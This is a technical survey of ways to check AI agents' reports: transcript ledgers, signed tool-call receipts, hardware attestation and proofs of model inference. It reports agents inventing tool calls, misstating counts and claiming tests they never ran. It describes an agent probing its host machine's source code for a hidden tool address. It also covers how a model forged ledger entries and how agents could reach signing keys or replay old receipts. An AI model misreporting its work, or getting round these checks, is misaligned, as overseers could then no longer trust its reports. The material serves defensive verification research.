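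Comparing two logs also requires deciding when two entries are the same. SWE-agent's transcripts drop some invisible line-ending characters that the ledger keeps, and in an earlier test this difference hid four altered tool outputs. Another harness, cline, stores long files in shortened form, which made 6 of 28 honest transcripts look incomplete. The comparison also ignores text shorter than 20 characters, so it wouldn't detect that a transcript had left out a command such as "pytest -q", though the list of processes would still contain the test run.

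An attacker who knows the rules can look for such gaps. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and the ledger and had it add one false entry to each of 100 transcripts. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 reused a sentence that the model had produced elsewhere in the run, and all succeeded because the software checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest cline transcripts.

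### Privacy and storage

A complete ledger contains everything the model read, which may include passwords, customer records and private messages. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain holds only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The content is stored elsewhere, with each entry encrypted under its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest.

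This also makes it possible to delete personal data. Kodathala's gateway erases old content but keeps its hash, so the chain stays valid. If someone else kept a copy of the text, a verifier can still check it against the hash. If nobody did, the verifier can tell only that something happened. An operator could exploit this by erasing inconvenient content early, so any agreement about the log should include the retention period.

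The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much space as the transcripts it checks, including a copy of them. But the version Dai and colleagues ran took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole transcript at every step and the ledger kept the successive versions. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The larger burden is probably writing comparison rules for each harness and updating them whenever its format changes.

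### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

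Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does, so Article 12 usually wouldn't cover a coding assistant. According to Zhao and colleagues, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log that only the harness writes might therefore satisfy it. Two technical standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may be more specific.

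## Signed receipts for tool calls

Logs kept outside the agent only help people who can access them. A customer who receives just the agent's report needs evidence included with it. A receipt is a signed record of one tool call, made by something other than the model, and is small enough to attach to the claim it supports.

### How a harness makes a receipt

In NabaOS, Basu's system, the harness runs each tool call and then makes a receipt protected by a message authentication code (MAC), whose key the model never receives. Here is the receipt for a search that found three emails from Alice.

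| Field | Content | Does the MAC cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | email_search | Yes |
| input_hash | SHA-256 of the search terms | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 of the raw output | Yes |
| timestamp_ms | The time, in milliseconds | Yes |
| result_count | 3 | No |
| facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| duration_ms | 150 | No |

The formula is

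MAC = HMAC-SHA256(key, id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms),

where the vertical bars join the fields into one message. HMAC is the standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. It hashes the key with the message, then hashes the key with the result.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the MAC, but the published formula leaves the count out. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change the 3 to a 5, and the MAC would still match. A verifier could catch the change by counting the emails in the raw output, if the harness kept it, because the MAC covers the output's hash. Adding the missing fields to the formula would be simpler.

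The harness and the verifier also have to hash exactly the same bytes. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), a proposed receipt format, gives the example of the word "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba without the quotation marks and 5aa762ae with them. A verifier that included the marks by mistake would reject a genuine receipt, so the format specifies exactly what to hash.

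### One receipt from search to warning

Suppose the user asked for Alice's messages, and the model miscounts them.

1. The harness runs the search and stores the receipt above.
2. It gives the model the three emails and the receipt's identifier. It also tells the model to label each factual claim by its source, such as direct tool output or inference, and to cite a receipt.
3. The model writes, "You have 5 emails from Alice", labels this as tool output and cites the receipt.
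4. The harness looks up the identifier. If no such receipt existed, the model would have invented the call.
5. It recomputes the MAC. A mismatch would mean that someone had altered the receipt.
6. It compares the model's 5 with the recorded 3 and warns the user.

The harness checks different kinds of claims differently. If the model had written "no emails matched", the harness would have checked that the count was zero. For "Alice seems worried", it checks only that there are emails from Alice, and tells the user that the model inferred the worry.

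The harness relies on the model to supply the labels. Basu found that Claude did so in about 92% of replies, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. The harness treats a reply without labels as unsupported. It can still catch an invented receipt or a wrong count, but it would have more trouble catching guesses that a model labelled as tool output.

### MACs and public-key signatures

A MAC works well when the harness checks its own receipts for its own user, but badly between a vendor and a customer, because the key a customer needs to verify receipts would also let them forge receipts.

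The vendor can instead keep the key and check receipts on request. The website described in wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* adds a MAC to each tool response. Anyone can send the response, its timestamp and the MAC to a public address to learn whether they match. This is convenient, but the customer has to trust the vendor's answer and can't check old receipts if the website shuts down.

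With a public-key signature, the customer can check a receipt offline but can't forge one. Once the customer has a copy, the vendor can't easily deny having issued it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this property agent non-repudiation and defines it to mean that nobody, including the agent's operator, can deny an action, change its recorded content or change its place in the sequence of events without a verifier noticing. A signature alone doesn't achieve this, because an operator who holds the private key can sign a changed record before anyone else has seen the original.

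The customer also needs the right public key. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns against taking it from the receipt itself, since a forger could sign with a new key and enclose the matching public key. The customer has to get the key from another source, such as a contract or the vendor's website.

xkumakichi's format doesn't record which key signed a receipt, so a genuine receipt can become impossible to verify after the signer retires the key. Someone who steals a key can also sign false receipts and backdate them to before the theft, so a reliable date has to come from another party.

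*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that cryptography can show which key signed a request, but not that a person understood and intended its effect.

### Matching prose to receipts

Software can check a receipt exactly. In tests of *Epistemic Guard*, it accepted all 200 genuine receipts and rejected all 200 altered ones. Checking the agent's prose against the receipts is much less reliable, because the software has to find each claim, decide which receipt it refers to and compare the two. FaithDetector had the same problem with transcripts.

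*VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on phone calls, reports a case in which an agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The tool log contained one replacement request and no cancellation. A receipt for that request would have been valid, and a careless checker could have accepted it as proof of both actions.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. 600 were correct, and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of error, with 200 for each kind. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that judges replies from features of their text, without using receipts.

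| Error added to the reply | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| A wrong fact, such as the sender's name | 89.1% | 68% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% | 60% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

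NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the correct scenarios, compared with 10% for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds to each reply. Basu reports that it detected 91% overall. But the six groups are the same size, and their detection rates average about 87%, so the overall figure is probably too high.

An invented tool call has no receipt, so checking for one should catch every invented call, yet NabaOS missed 5.8% of them. It presumably missed them because it misread the prose, not because the cryptography failed. The Chinese results show misreading more clearly. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, and NabaOS sometimes misread them when comparing them with the digits in a receipt.

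Basu designed both NabaOS and the benchmark, and created the errors by editing correct replies, such as by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Receipts can reveal exactly this kind of mismatch. Agents' own errors are often vaguer, like the agent's claim that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs. So the benchmark is good evidence that receipts help catch clear contradictions, but detection rates could be much lower in ordinary use.

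### Why Epistemic Guard did worse on live runs

Sean Maxwell's *Epistemic Guard* places a proxy between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy signs a receipt for each call and records whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. After the agent replies, a small language model looks for claims of completed actions. Fixed rules then check whether each claim has a successful receipt with the same kind of action and the same target. For instance, if the agent says it wrote to config.json, a receipt for another file doesn't support the claim. Maxwell tested the system on prepared cases and live runs.

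| | 250 frozen cases | 60 live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 76.67% |
| Unsupported replies caught | 118 of 122 (96.72%) | 25 of 26 (96.15%) |
| False alarms on acceptable replies | 13 of 128 (10.16%) | 13 of 34 (38.24%) |

The detection rate barely changed, so the drop in accuracy came almost entirely from false alarms. Six of the 13 false alarms in the live runs involved tools whose names the software didn't recognise, such as "execute_sql". In the other seven, the agent honestly wrote that it had tried something but failed. The software split the sentence at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success.

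Those seven errors are more worrying. When *Epistemic Guard* raises an alarm, it can prompt the agent to rewrite its reply. Maxwell accepts more false alarms because each only causes a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt stored data. But an agent that has to rewrite an honest admission of failure might leave the admission out.

The frozen cases also tested the matching less thoroughly. In 100 of the 250, the agent had no tools, so there were no receipts to match. On those cases, the software was 91% accurate whether or not it used receipts. In the live runs, the receipts cut false alarms from 24 to 13.

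Maxwell assembled both test sets. He labelled 50 of the frozen cases himself, and language models labelled the 100 cases without tools, which he then checked. For the live cases, rules fixed in advance determined the labels from the exchanges between the agent and the tools. The live test is therefore the better guide, though with only 60 cases, the true accuracy on it could be from about 65% to 86%. Mistral NeMo, a general-purpose language model, did about as well on the same 60 cases. It caught all 26 unsupported replies but raised 12 false alarms.

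If one reply in ten contains an unsupported claim, an alarm at the live rates raises the probability of such a claim from 10% to only about 22% (a likelihood ratio of about 2.5), so most alarms would be false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 0.7%, although the true figure could be closer to 3% because the live test had only 26 unsupported replies.

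### Binding a claim to its evidence

One way to make matching easier is to record which claim each receipt supports. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, start from the problem that a genuine citation and a genuine log can come from different runs. An agent could cite today's document next to a log that shows it reading last month's version. Their receipts combine everything in one hash. In simplified form,

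binding = SHA-256(run | claim | position | evidence | source),

where

- "run" is a hash of the agent's recorded actions up to and including its answer,
- "claim" is a hash of the exact words of the claim,
- "position" says where those words appear in the answer or action,
- "evidence" is a hash of the references to the supporting passages, and
- "source" identifies the run's settings and the version of the documents.

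If someone moves the receipt to another claim or another run, the hash no longer matches. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such swaps, and the check caught 1,275. Claim swaps were especially hard to detect without this binding. Storing the citation and the log separately exposed 18% of them, and giving both the same run number exposed 23%, compared with 99% for the full binding.

A receipt can correctly link a claim to a passage that doesn't support it, so Hu and colleagues check support separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. Under this rule, a source that says "the migration did not delete customer records" would pass as support for "the migration did delete customer records". In one experiment, the integrity check rejected all 144 altered receipts, but the word-overlap rule accepted all 16 claims written to defeat it.

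A stricter rule, which also checks for conflicting numbers, names and negations, accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 pairs of claims and passages labelled by people, compared with 32.3% for the word rule. On kinds of error not used to develop it, the stricter rule accepted 9.4%. But it also confirmed fewer of the claims that needed support, 45% compared with 58%.

Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run is honest. If it isn't, the receipt will still bind the claim to the record, even though the record is false.

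### Who should sign

A receipt is only as independent as whoever holds the signing key.

| Signer | What it can observe | Who could make a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent's own process | The calls that pass through that code | Any code in the same process, and the operator |
| The harness, with a key that the model can't read | Every call the harness runs | The operator |
| A proxy between the agent and its tools | Requests and responses that pass through it | Whoever runs the proxy, often the same operator |
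| The service that receives the request | The request, and what the service did with it | The service |

NabaOS is probably enough for a developer who runs the harness and wants protection from a model's invented calls. A customer who doesn't trust the vendor gains little from it, because the vendor controls the harness and the key. A proxy protects the key better from the agent, but not from a vendor that also runs the proxy.

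Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore has the receiving service sign. His system, Sello, works as follows.

1. The agent's owner gives it an authorization token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The agent shows the token when it calls a service.
3. The service carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
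4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the encrypted version and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the service's signature and decrypts the receipt.

Even someone who controls the agent and its harness can't forge such a receipt without the service's key. Someone who steals a key can't easily backdate receipts either, because Sello checks whether the key was valid when the log added the receipt. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it took about 0.28, excluding the time to reach the log.

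The main obstacle is adoption, since no service used Sello when Figuera wrote and services have little reason to start unless a regulator or a payment system requires receipts. A dishonest service could also collude with the agent's operator to issue a false receipt, though the receipt would look suspicious if other services that should have been involved had no record of the action. Figuera also acknowledges that an action involving no service leaves no receipt.

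That last limit rules Sello out for the developer's 412 tests, because the agent runs them in its own sandbox. To get a receipt from another party, the developer could have an outside testing service run the tests and sign the result together with a hash of the code.

A second signature can help if the signers are independent. In xkumakichi's format, the agent signs each receipt, and the party that delegated the work can sign it too. That party should at least check that it requested the call and that the input hash matches. If it signs whatever it receives, its signature adds no verification. Two keys controlled by one operator aren't independent, and even separate parties can agree to sign a false receipt.

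### Keys within the agent's reach

An agent that can read the signing key can forge receipts. Programs often keep keys in environment variables, and the programs they start normally inherit those variables. *Epistemic Guard* removes the key from the environment before starting a tool, and none of 40 test calls exposed it. If the operator keeps the key in a file instead, the proxy has to run under a separate user account, because any command the agent runs under the proxy's account can read the file.

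Agents sometimes explore the machine they run on. In the trial that wshoffner.dev describes, agents had to find and use a formatting tool on a public website. One agent read the experiment's source code on the local machine and found the tool's hidden address. It never tried the address because it assumed that it wasn't live yet. The signing key was out of reach on the website's hosting platform, but a key stored with the code would have been exposed. After that, every agent started in an empty folder.

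### Replayed receipts

An agent that skipped today's test run could attach yesterday's receipt, which would still be valid. The website trial shows a simple defence. Its author ran 78 agents in several rounds, hiding the tool differently each time, and accepted a claimed success only if it passed three checks:

- The MAC had to match the response and its time.
- The time had to fall within that round, which ruled out receipts from earlier rounds.
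- No other agent could have submitted the same MAC, which stopped several agents from sharing one success.

In the end, 53 successes passed. The receipts caught less fabrication than the author had expected, because most agents that failed reported the failure. They also confirmed some true reports that might otherwise have been rejected. One model listed only one request for a task that needed at least two, and it garbled its copy of the response. Its receipt still matched the original data, which confirmed that it had succeeded.

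If two agents submit the same receipt, the uniqueness check shows that at least one of them copied it, but not which one. The author could have avoided this ambiguity by giving each agent a different text to format. The MAC would then have covered a website response containing something specific to that agent.

A nonce does the same job more generally. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) explains that the nonce must be part of the data the proof covers, because otherwise someone could attach a new nonce to an old proof. The verifier must also keep a record of the nonces it has already accepted. The receipt model in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) uses an identifier for each request, and the verifier checks that the identifier is unique and belongs to that request.

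Without a nonce or identifier, it is hard to tell a copied receipt from a receipt for a repeated action. Sello treats receipts as one event if they have the same key, token, action, input, output and time to the second. Two identical payments in the same second would therefore count as one if the service returned the same response to both. A dishonest service could also make an old event count as a new one by signing it again with a later time.

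### Calls outside the proxy

Calls that bypass a proxy are missing from its receipts, just as they are from its logs, so a true claim can look false. If the agent runs the 412 tests through a built-in shell instead of the proxy, there is no receipt for the run, and *Epistemic Guard* would treat an honest report as unsupported.

An operator can avoid this by removing the built-in tools or sending their calls through the proxy too. The version of *Epistemic Guard* that Maxwell tested handles only tool servers that run on the same machine. To cover a remote server, the operator has to either add a local bridge or let code in the agent's process make the receipts, and the second option puts the key back within reach of that process.

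### Tools that falsely report success

If a tool returns a false result, the receipt will be an authentic record of that false result. Morrow and Sogomonian give the example of an industrial control system that confirms a command to change its settings, but the service that needs the new settings fails to restart. A receipt for the command would show success despite this failure.

Farley's main type of receipt records whether a proxy allowed a call. Even a correct "allow" receipt can mislead, because it doesn't show that the call then ran or did what the agent says it did.

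Agents often fail to notice such errors themselves. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also saw a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general caution.

Searches that wrongly return nothing are a particularly hard case for signed receipts. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied commercial data services that can return zero results without reporting an error. Of 192 agent sessions, 94 ended with an empty response of this kind. Agents tried another search term in 11 of those 94 sessions and never recovered any results. In 41% of the 94, the agent gave the user a false negative, and in 12% it supplied an invented number.

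NabaOS could catch an invented number the agent attributed to the search, because the receipt wouldn't contain it. But it would confirm the false "nothing found" claim, because the receipt's count is zero. The 91.3% in Basu's benchmark covers only cases where the tool returned results and the agent denied it.

It is unclear how common silent failures are. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic detector on real recorded responses that the tools had marked as successful, and it flagged 0.80% of them. It had also flagged 1.39% of artificial responses with nothing wrong, so many of the flagged real responses could be false alarms. But all the flagged real responses came from 54 of the 427 tools, which suggests that an operator could start by checking a few unreliable tools.

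To catch a false success, the verifier needs a receipt for a separate check of the result. In the industrial example, Morrow and Sogomonian propose tying the receipt to the step that verifies the restart. An agent that sends an email could similarly get one receipt for the send command and another from the recipient's mail server.

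## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

A vendor's signed receipt shows which key signed it. But because the vendor controls the machine, the customer can't tell whether that key belongs to the harness the vendor described or to a modified copy that reports failures as passes. Attestation is meant to solve this problem with a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, about which software ran on the machine. The key that signs this statement is inside the processor, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

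### Remote attestation step by step

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, and the verifier judges that evidence. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches that the attester can produce evidence securely. A reference value provider supplies the values that good evidence should contain, and the relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion.

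Suppose a company runs coding agents for customers on its own server and has published the source code of its harness. The developer with the 412 tests is one of the customers and acts as both verifier and relying party.

1. The developer builds the harness from the published source and computes its hash, which serves as the reference value. This works only if everyone who builds the harness gets exactly the same bytes.
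2. When the company's server starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on up to the harness. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The harness generates a key pair for signing receipts and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The developer sends a nonce, such as 7c1e90b4.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the harness's public key.
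6. The developer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is right, that the measurements match the reference values, and that the firmware has no known flaws.
7. From then on, the developer accepts receipts signed with the harness's key.

Each layer has to measure the next because a modified program could report the original's hash as its own. The chain also records only the software's state when it loaded. If someone exploits a bug in the harness an hour later, the measurements will still match.

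Timestamps are another weak point. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many protected environments have no clock of their own and must rely on an outside clock, which the company could set to any time. The developer can avoid depending on that clock by sending a new nonce with each request and requiring the receipt to include it.

### Trusted execution environments

The harness's key is useful only if the company can't copy it from memory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a hardware-isolated part of a computer that protects code and data even from the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the main versions for servers, each protect a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*,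 TDX lets a remote party check that a virtual machine has this protection and that the components it depends on are up to date.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory TDX and SEV-SNP alone do not protect from the host. Confidential GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected memory and attestation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and includes a hash of it in its own report, so a user can verify both.

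Hardware attestation can identify the model only if the model runs on the attested hardware. If an attested harness sends its prompts to another company's model, the attestation can show which address the harness contacted, but not which model answered.

### What an attested test run shows

Suppose the company's harness passes every check and signs a receipt for the test run, with a hash of the code and an exit code of 0.

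| Claim | What attestation adds to the receipt |
|---|---|
| The published harness started on protected hardware | Direct evidence |
| That harness ran the test command and received exit code 0 | Strong evidence, if the agent's commands can't alter the harness |
| The tests still check what they used to | Nothing, unless the harness compares them with the originals |
| Data that came from outside was true | Nothing |
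| The bug is gone | Nothing |

The condition in the second row is hard for a coding agent to meet because it needs a shell. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest a program that wraps around an agent and filters its replies. The developer loads the agent afterwards, so the measurements don't cover it. If the agent could run arbitrary commands inside the protected environment, it might bypass the filter. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no code of their own, but a coding agent of that kind can still run commands through its shell.

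Omega's design uses privilege levels inside the virtual machine to isolate agents from the software that measures them and logs their calls. The agents run at the lowest level, and that software runs above them. However, Bodea and colleagues had not yet built this isolation into the prototype they tested, so their experiments don't show how well it would hold against an agent with a shell.

Attestation also provides little evidence about behaviour. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well, for agents on supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, derives rules from the job an agent is authorised to do and attests whether the agent's observed actions satisfy them. This attestation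 could support a claim like "I did not change the tests", but only if AEGIS observed every relevant action and the rules covered changes to the tests.

### Attested agents and their overhead

Jin and colleagues built their system to catch a different false claim, in which a company says that its agent uses a safety filter, or guardrail, but doesn't run it. The wrapper program contains a publicly available guardrail. For each request x and reply r, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with

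d = Hash(x, r),

so nobody can attach the report to another reply. In trials, a verifier detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the report and all 100 changes to the reply.

A reply can still be unsafe even if its report is valid. One of the guardrails flagged only 54% of the unsafe content in a test. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company could also search for harmful replies that get past it.

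Omega covers more of what an agent does. It logs tool calls, messages between agents and policy decisions, and returns the relevant part of the log with the result. The user sends a nonce with each request and gets a report covering the model, the agent, the input and the output. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report guarantees that a genuine copy of Omega computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

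| System | Hardware | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer; each attestation took about 0.1 seconds |
| Omega | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | Each turn took 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers |

The cost per hour differed more. Jin and colleagues needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, while a small one at $0.0104 could run the same agent without protection. Most of that 18.5-fold difference comes from memory, since everything the guardrail needs has to fit inside the protected environment. The added cost would presumably be much lower for an operator who already uses large machines.

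Omega's 7% and 36% figures exclude the time needed to measure the software. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can store and reuse most of these results, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for each new input and output. The tests also ran without the internal isolation, though Bodea and colleagues estimate it would add at most 0.03%.

Newer hardware doesn't seem to make attestation much slower. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for protecting AI workloads in general, attests an application together with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H200 GPU. This took about 1.18 seconds, 1.27% longer than attesting the virtual machine and GPU alone. A delay of a second or two at the start hardly matters for an agent that works for several minutes.

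### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks showed that people with physical access to a server could extract the keys behind its attestation reports. Both attacks used a device placed between the processor and its memory to watch the encrypted traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, puts the equipment at about $1,000. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside any protection.

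With such a key, the company in the example could forge a report that contains the right measurements and its own public key. It could then sign a receipt for 412 passing tests without running any.

The chip makers declined to treat this as a flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. Buyers could easily have expected more, because an Intel page by Kodalapura lists protection against simple physical attacks, including memory probing, among TDX's objectives. AMD has made one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that in December 2025 the company released updates for a different attack that also needs physical access, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

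According to The Hacker News (2025), there was no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

Attacks became cheaper and more varied in 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Whose reports the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | AMD's |
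| Mior | Control of the host's software | AMD's |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Intel's |

Fabricked and Mior are the more surprising results, because these environments are mainly meant to keep out a malicious host. Both attacks interfere with how the chip routes memory traffic, so the protections never start properly. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes reading and changing a protected machine's memory, as well as forging valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in the same AMD machines. Unlike physical attacks such as TEE.fail, software attacks can often be fixed with firmware updates, and a verifier can then reject reports from older versions.

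*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can't tell when the data it reads from memory is out of date. A device that costs $159 in parts makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, this lets an attacker give a machine with a backdoor the measurements of a trusted one. The attacker has to visit the server once and can do everything else remotely.

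The value of an attested receipt therefore depends on who could have carried out such an attack. If the server is in the company's own building, the company has both the access and the motive, so the receipt is weak evidence that no deliberate fraud occurred. It is still good evidence that the harness was up to date and that nobody forgot to switch on a guardrail. If the server belongs to a large cloud provider, the company would need an insider's help or a flaw in the host's software. Nobody knows how often such attacks have happened in practice.

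### Finding out where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report often doesn't show whose building the server is in. The forum post distinguishes between isolating the software, measuring it, and having custody of the hardware, and argues that Intel's and AMD's attestation covers only the first two. Google's cloud, for example, didn't sign TDX reports to show that the machine was in a Google data centre. The post's author could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and get a report that looked the same.

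Amazon's Nitro reports do identify the operator, because Amazon signs them. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way TDX and SEV-SNP do, so its users have to trust Amazon completely. Jin and colleagues state this assumption openly and make it because their agent already runs on Amazon's servers.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from Intel, proposes a separate signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A cloud provider, the owner or another endorser signs the statement, and a verifier matches the identifier in it to the one in the attestation report. Intel's software sets these statements to expire after five years by default. A machine could change owners long before then, so the draft recommends shorter periods. A developer with few machines to check could also keep a list of known ones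 and reject reports from others.

A connection can also end up at the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into an attack that redirects a client to a compromised server just after the client has checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A developer who sends private source code over such a connection discloses it to the compromised machine. Receipts should be less vulnerable, because that machine doesn't have the genuine harness's signing key.

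### Proofs that a website sent particular data

Sometimes the evidence a verifier wants is on a website, such as a test service's results page or a flight booking. The agent could save the page, but anyone could have written the saved file.

A record of a session over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, doesn't prove what the server sent. The server proves its identity at the start of the connection, but after that both sides protect their messages with shared secret keys. As with a MAC, the agent holds the keys, so it could have written the server's half of the conversation itself.

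TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, avoids this by bringing in another party, called the notary.

1. The agent's software and the notary open the connection together, and each holds only part of the session keys. To the website, this looks like an ordinary visitor.
2. They encrypt the request with a method that lets two parties compute a result jointly without showing each other their secrets. The notary never sees the page or the agent's password.
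3. The agent's software commits to the encrypted response before it has everything it would need to forge one.
4. The notary signs the commitment. The agent can later reveal one line of the page, such as "412 passed", and keep the rest hidden.

The main advantage of using a notary over service-signed receipts, such as Sello's, is that the website doesn't have to change anything. The main weakness is that the notary and the agent's operator together hold all the keys, so they can forge any page if they cooperate. A developer can remove this risk by acting as the notary, but then has to be online during the session and can't use the result to convince anyone else. The verifier also has to trust the organisations that issue websites' certificates.

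A valid proof shows that the server sent the text, but it doesn't show who wrote the text or whether it is true. An agent could post "412 passed" in a public comment, load the page, and obtain a valid proof that a well-known website sent those words. The verifier therefore has to check the exact address and which part of the page the words came from.

A TEE can also replace the notary. In the system Jin and colleagues built, the measured program can reject any server that lacks a specific certificate, a technique called certificate pinning. Its attestation then covers which service it contacted. The verifier must trust the hardware instead of a notary, and still has to decide whether to trust the service.

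### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A company that runs a language model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With each reply, the company can then supply a proof that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights, trust the hardware or run the model.

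Checking a long computation can take much less work than doing it, and matrix multiplication shows why. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the company says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of n numbers, v, and check that

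A × (B × v) = C × v,

which takes only 3n². With n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times less work. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, and v is uniformly random, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. The company must fix C before it learns v, as with the random samples of simulations.

This check still requires the verifier to see A, B and C. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar random checks to committed values that stay hidden, and it has to cover every step of the model. Steps that use more than multiplication and addition are harder to prove. The model also has to use whole-number arithmetic, so the company usually proves a rounded version of the model.

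Producing the proof is the slow part. Basu reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. At 2,000 times slower, proving a reply that took three seconds would take 100 minutes. zkAgent, a 2026 system designed for agents, still needs minutes per query, and proving typically requires specialised GPU hardware. By comparison, Omega needed 15.6 seconds to measure its model and could reuse the result. A company could reduce the work by proving only the replies that customers dispute, provided it saved the exact prompt and any random numbers the model used.

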